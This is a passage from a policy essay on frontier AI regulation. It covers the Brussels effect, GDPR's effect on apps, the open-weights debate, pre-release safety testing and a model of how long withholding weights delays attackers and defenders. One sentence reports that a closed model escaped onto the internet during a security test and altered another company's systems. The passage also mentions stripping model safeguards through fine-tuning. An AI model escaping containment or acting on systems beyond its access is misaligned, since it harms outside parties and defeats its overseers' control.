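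Registration fees create a more direct unfairness. New York and Illinois recover part of their regulators' costs from registered large developers. If the total is fixed, each foreign developer that fails to register leaves a larger share for those that do. The sums are probably small, but registered companies would be helping to pay for the supervision of a competitor that ignores the law.

The complaint gets stronger as the rules get stricter. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin (2026) separates rules on how people use AI inside a country from rules on developing more capable systems at the global frontier. He considers the first kind broadly feasible, but thinks structural constraints weaken traditional regulation of frontier development. Having to publish a framework barely slows a developer down, but having to wait six months for a licence would give a real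 lead to a foreign rival that released a model in that time.

### The Brussels effect and the free download

Strict rules can also spread abroad without any foreign regulator adopting them. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, named this the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and developed it in a 2020 book. A multinational company that has to meet European rules may find it cheapest to follow them everywhere, which Bradford calls the *de facto* effect. Having paid to comply, the company may then lobby its own government to impose the same rules on its domestic rivals. Bradford calls the resulting legislation the *de jure* effect.

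Bradford sets five conditions for the *de facto* effect. They give different answers for hosted models and published weights.

| Condition | Developer sells hosted access | Developer only publishes weights |
|---|---|---|
| The market is too large to give up | Yes, for most companies with global ambitions | Weak, because a European download earns nothing directly |
| The regulator can enforce its rules | Partly, since the AI Office is small | Much less if the developer has no European assets |
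| The rules are stricter than elsewhere | Yes | Yes for models with systemic risk; much less below that level |
| Companies cannot escape by moving | Yes, because the customers stay in Europe | Partly, because a licence can exclude Europeans |
| Serving each market differently costs too much | Partly, since the developer can show Europeans a different version | Yes, because everyone downloads the same file |

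Open weights meet the last condition because if a developer changes its training to satisfy the Commission, users in Nairobi and New York get the changed model too. Safety documents work the same way, since anyone can read a framework once it is online. But a free download largely fails the first condition, and Meta's decision to exclude European developers from some Llama licences shows that leaving can be an easy alternative. Developers that publish weights are therefore likely either to comply worldwide or to exclude Europe from their licences. Those that use free weights to win European API customers are the most likely to comply.

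Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?* noted during the debate over an earlier bill that California produces 14.5% of American GDP and is home to major AI developers, so its rules could set a wider standard. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer object to this influence in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, accusing California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of trying to "impose their will on the rest of the country". Companies do tend to publish one framework for everyone, but being able to read it does not make people in Texas worse off, and the state laws leave developers free to sell the same model there.

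There is some evidence that legislators are copying one another. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says the California law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Several contributors to the report have since joined organisations with a stake in the subject, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California agency that receives incident reports. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, goes further, arguing that the three states' laws together pull American regulation towards something comparable to the EU AI Act.

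That resemblance doesn't prove that the EU shaped SB 53. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024, before the EU's duties applied or SB 53 existed. The EU and California then required large developers to do roughly what those companies were already doing. Much of the influence therefore came from the companies.

### What happened to apps under European data protection law

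The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to apply in May 2018, is the standard example of the Brussels effect. Microsoft extended the GDPR's main privacy rights to customers worldwide, while the *Los Angeles Times* and *Chicago Tribune* blocked European readers. Developers of open-weight models now have a similar choice between following EU rules worldwide and withholding their models from Europe.

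The GDPR also provides the best-known evidence that European rules can reduce supply. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps on the Google Play store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by about half. The paper also uses a model of supply and demand to estimate that the law cut consumers' benefits from apps by roughly a third in the long run.

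These effects are large, but the study has no clean comparison group because the regulation affected apps worldwide at once. Other changes in the store during 2018 could explain part of the fall. Many of the apps that left had few users. The estimate of lost benefits depends on the assumption that some new apps would have become unexpected hits, which is plausible but hard to check.

The GDPR is a weak comparison for AI safety laws that cover frontier models. It applied to a student with one free app as well as to Google, and it restricted the personal data that many free apps relied on for advertising income. SB 53 applies to a handful of developers and does not remove a source of revenue. The EU's duties for ordinary general-purpose models are more like the GDPR, since even a small developer may need a copyright policy and a summary of its training content. A research group that publishes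 several models a year could decide not to release them in Europe. If AI laws cause a GDPR-style loss, it is most likely to appear among developers of models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 operations.

### What companies want for open weights

In July 2026 the dispute shifted from disclosure to restrictions, after the Trump administration threatened Chinese developers with sanctions. More than 200 organisations responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without paying frontier-model prices or depending on one supplier. They also argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'.

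The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It calls for more public computing resources and asks governments to avoid "premature restrictions". It does not discuss SB 53 or the other disclosure laws, and a company could sign it while supporting all of them.

Several signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computers containing those chips, so a free model increases demand for what they sell. Meta and Mistral publish model weights. OpenAI, which earns most of its money from closed models, also signed, but Anthropic did not.

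A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote separately that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). He wants safety testing for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed, along with chip export controls and action against industrial-scale distillation. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with free ones and which Chinese companies have allegedly distilled. If testing revealed a danger, it would also hurt an open-weight rival more, since only Anthropic could fix its model after release.

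### Reviewing dangerous models before release

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that the campaign for open weights went too far. The Trump administration's voluntary safety review for frontier models apparently excludes open-weight ones. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy asks why Meta should be able to skip the same testing for Muse Spark 1.2 just because it plans to publish the weights.

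The usual objection is that testing an open model is pointless if users can remove its safeguards in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. This answer is incomplete, because the company behind a closed model can watch for such attempts and close the customer's account. A better reply is that evaluators can remove the safeguards themselves and then test the model. If it gives real help with making poliovirus, that is a reason to keep the weights private, and the finding is useful only before release.

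Others want a compulsory check. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls for a mandatory process to decide whether frontier models are safe to release to the public. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers, in which a developer opens its model further as it produces more evidence that it has reduced the risks. Any of these schemes would go well beyond the five laws now in force, none of which requires a developer to get official permission before publishing a model. They would also revive the fairness problem in a serious form. To address it, MacCarthy would make compliance a condition of access to the American market for both foreign and domestic models, which he thinks would also give Washington something to bargain with in safety talks with China.

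In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) warns that restrictions may move risk instead of reducing it. People who cannot get an open model legally may use unofficial copies or providers outside Western regulation, where nobody monitors them. Countries without computing infrastructure would also become more dependent on foreign cloud companies. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs.

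Gomes draws his evidence for displacement from related areas. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and in a 2025 survey 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but not how many would evade a ban on one dangerous model if many safer ones remained available. He proposes instead building verification into chips so that officials could check what large computers were doing. He acknowledges that existing chips without this feature would remain in use for years.

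Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns the disagreement into a calculation. Withholding a model delays only the people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. If a group finds substitutes at an average rate of λ per year, the capability it gains from an immediate release, measured t years later, is:

gain = q × e^(−λt)

In the baseline case, Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers, who can steal or distil models, find substitutes for a private model at a rate of 0.95 a year, compared with 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, 61% of the attackers would have a substitute anyway, so releasing the model would give access to another 39%. It would give access to another 50% of the defenders. On those assumptions, keeping the model private holds back defenders more than the attackers it was meant to stop.

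Opportunists with no skills or contacts are very unlikely to find a substitute for a model that is kept private, so releasing its weights gives them almost the full benefit. Nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Commey tested four policies, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions, and each came out best under some assumptions. The rates at which attackers find substitutes are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for a real model, and they would differ by danger. Skilled hackers may find a substitute for a model that finds software vulnerabilities within months, which favours giving defenders the model quickly. For biological weapons, opportunists matter more and defenders need years to develop vaccines, so the same calculation could favour keeping the weights private.
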